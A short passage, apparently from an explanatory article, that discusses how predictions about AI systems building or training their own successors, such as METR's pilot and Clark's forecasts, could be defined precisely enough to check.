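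Precise definitions would help keep such interests from deciding who was right. METR's pilot asked about a defined amount of progress, though a panel would still have to estimate how much progress had occurred. Clark's wording, that an AI "could plausibly" build its successor, leaves more room for argument, because a company might have such a system and never let it try. It would be easier to check his nearer-term prediction that within a year or two a model smaller than the most advanced ones will train its own successor from start to finish.
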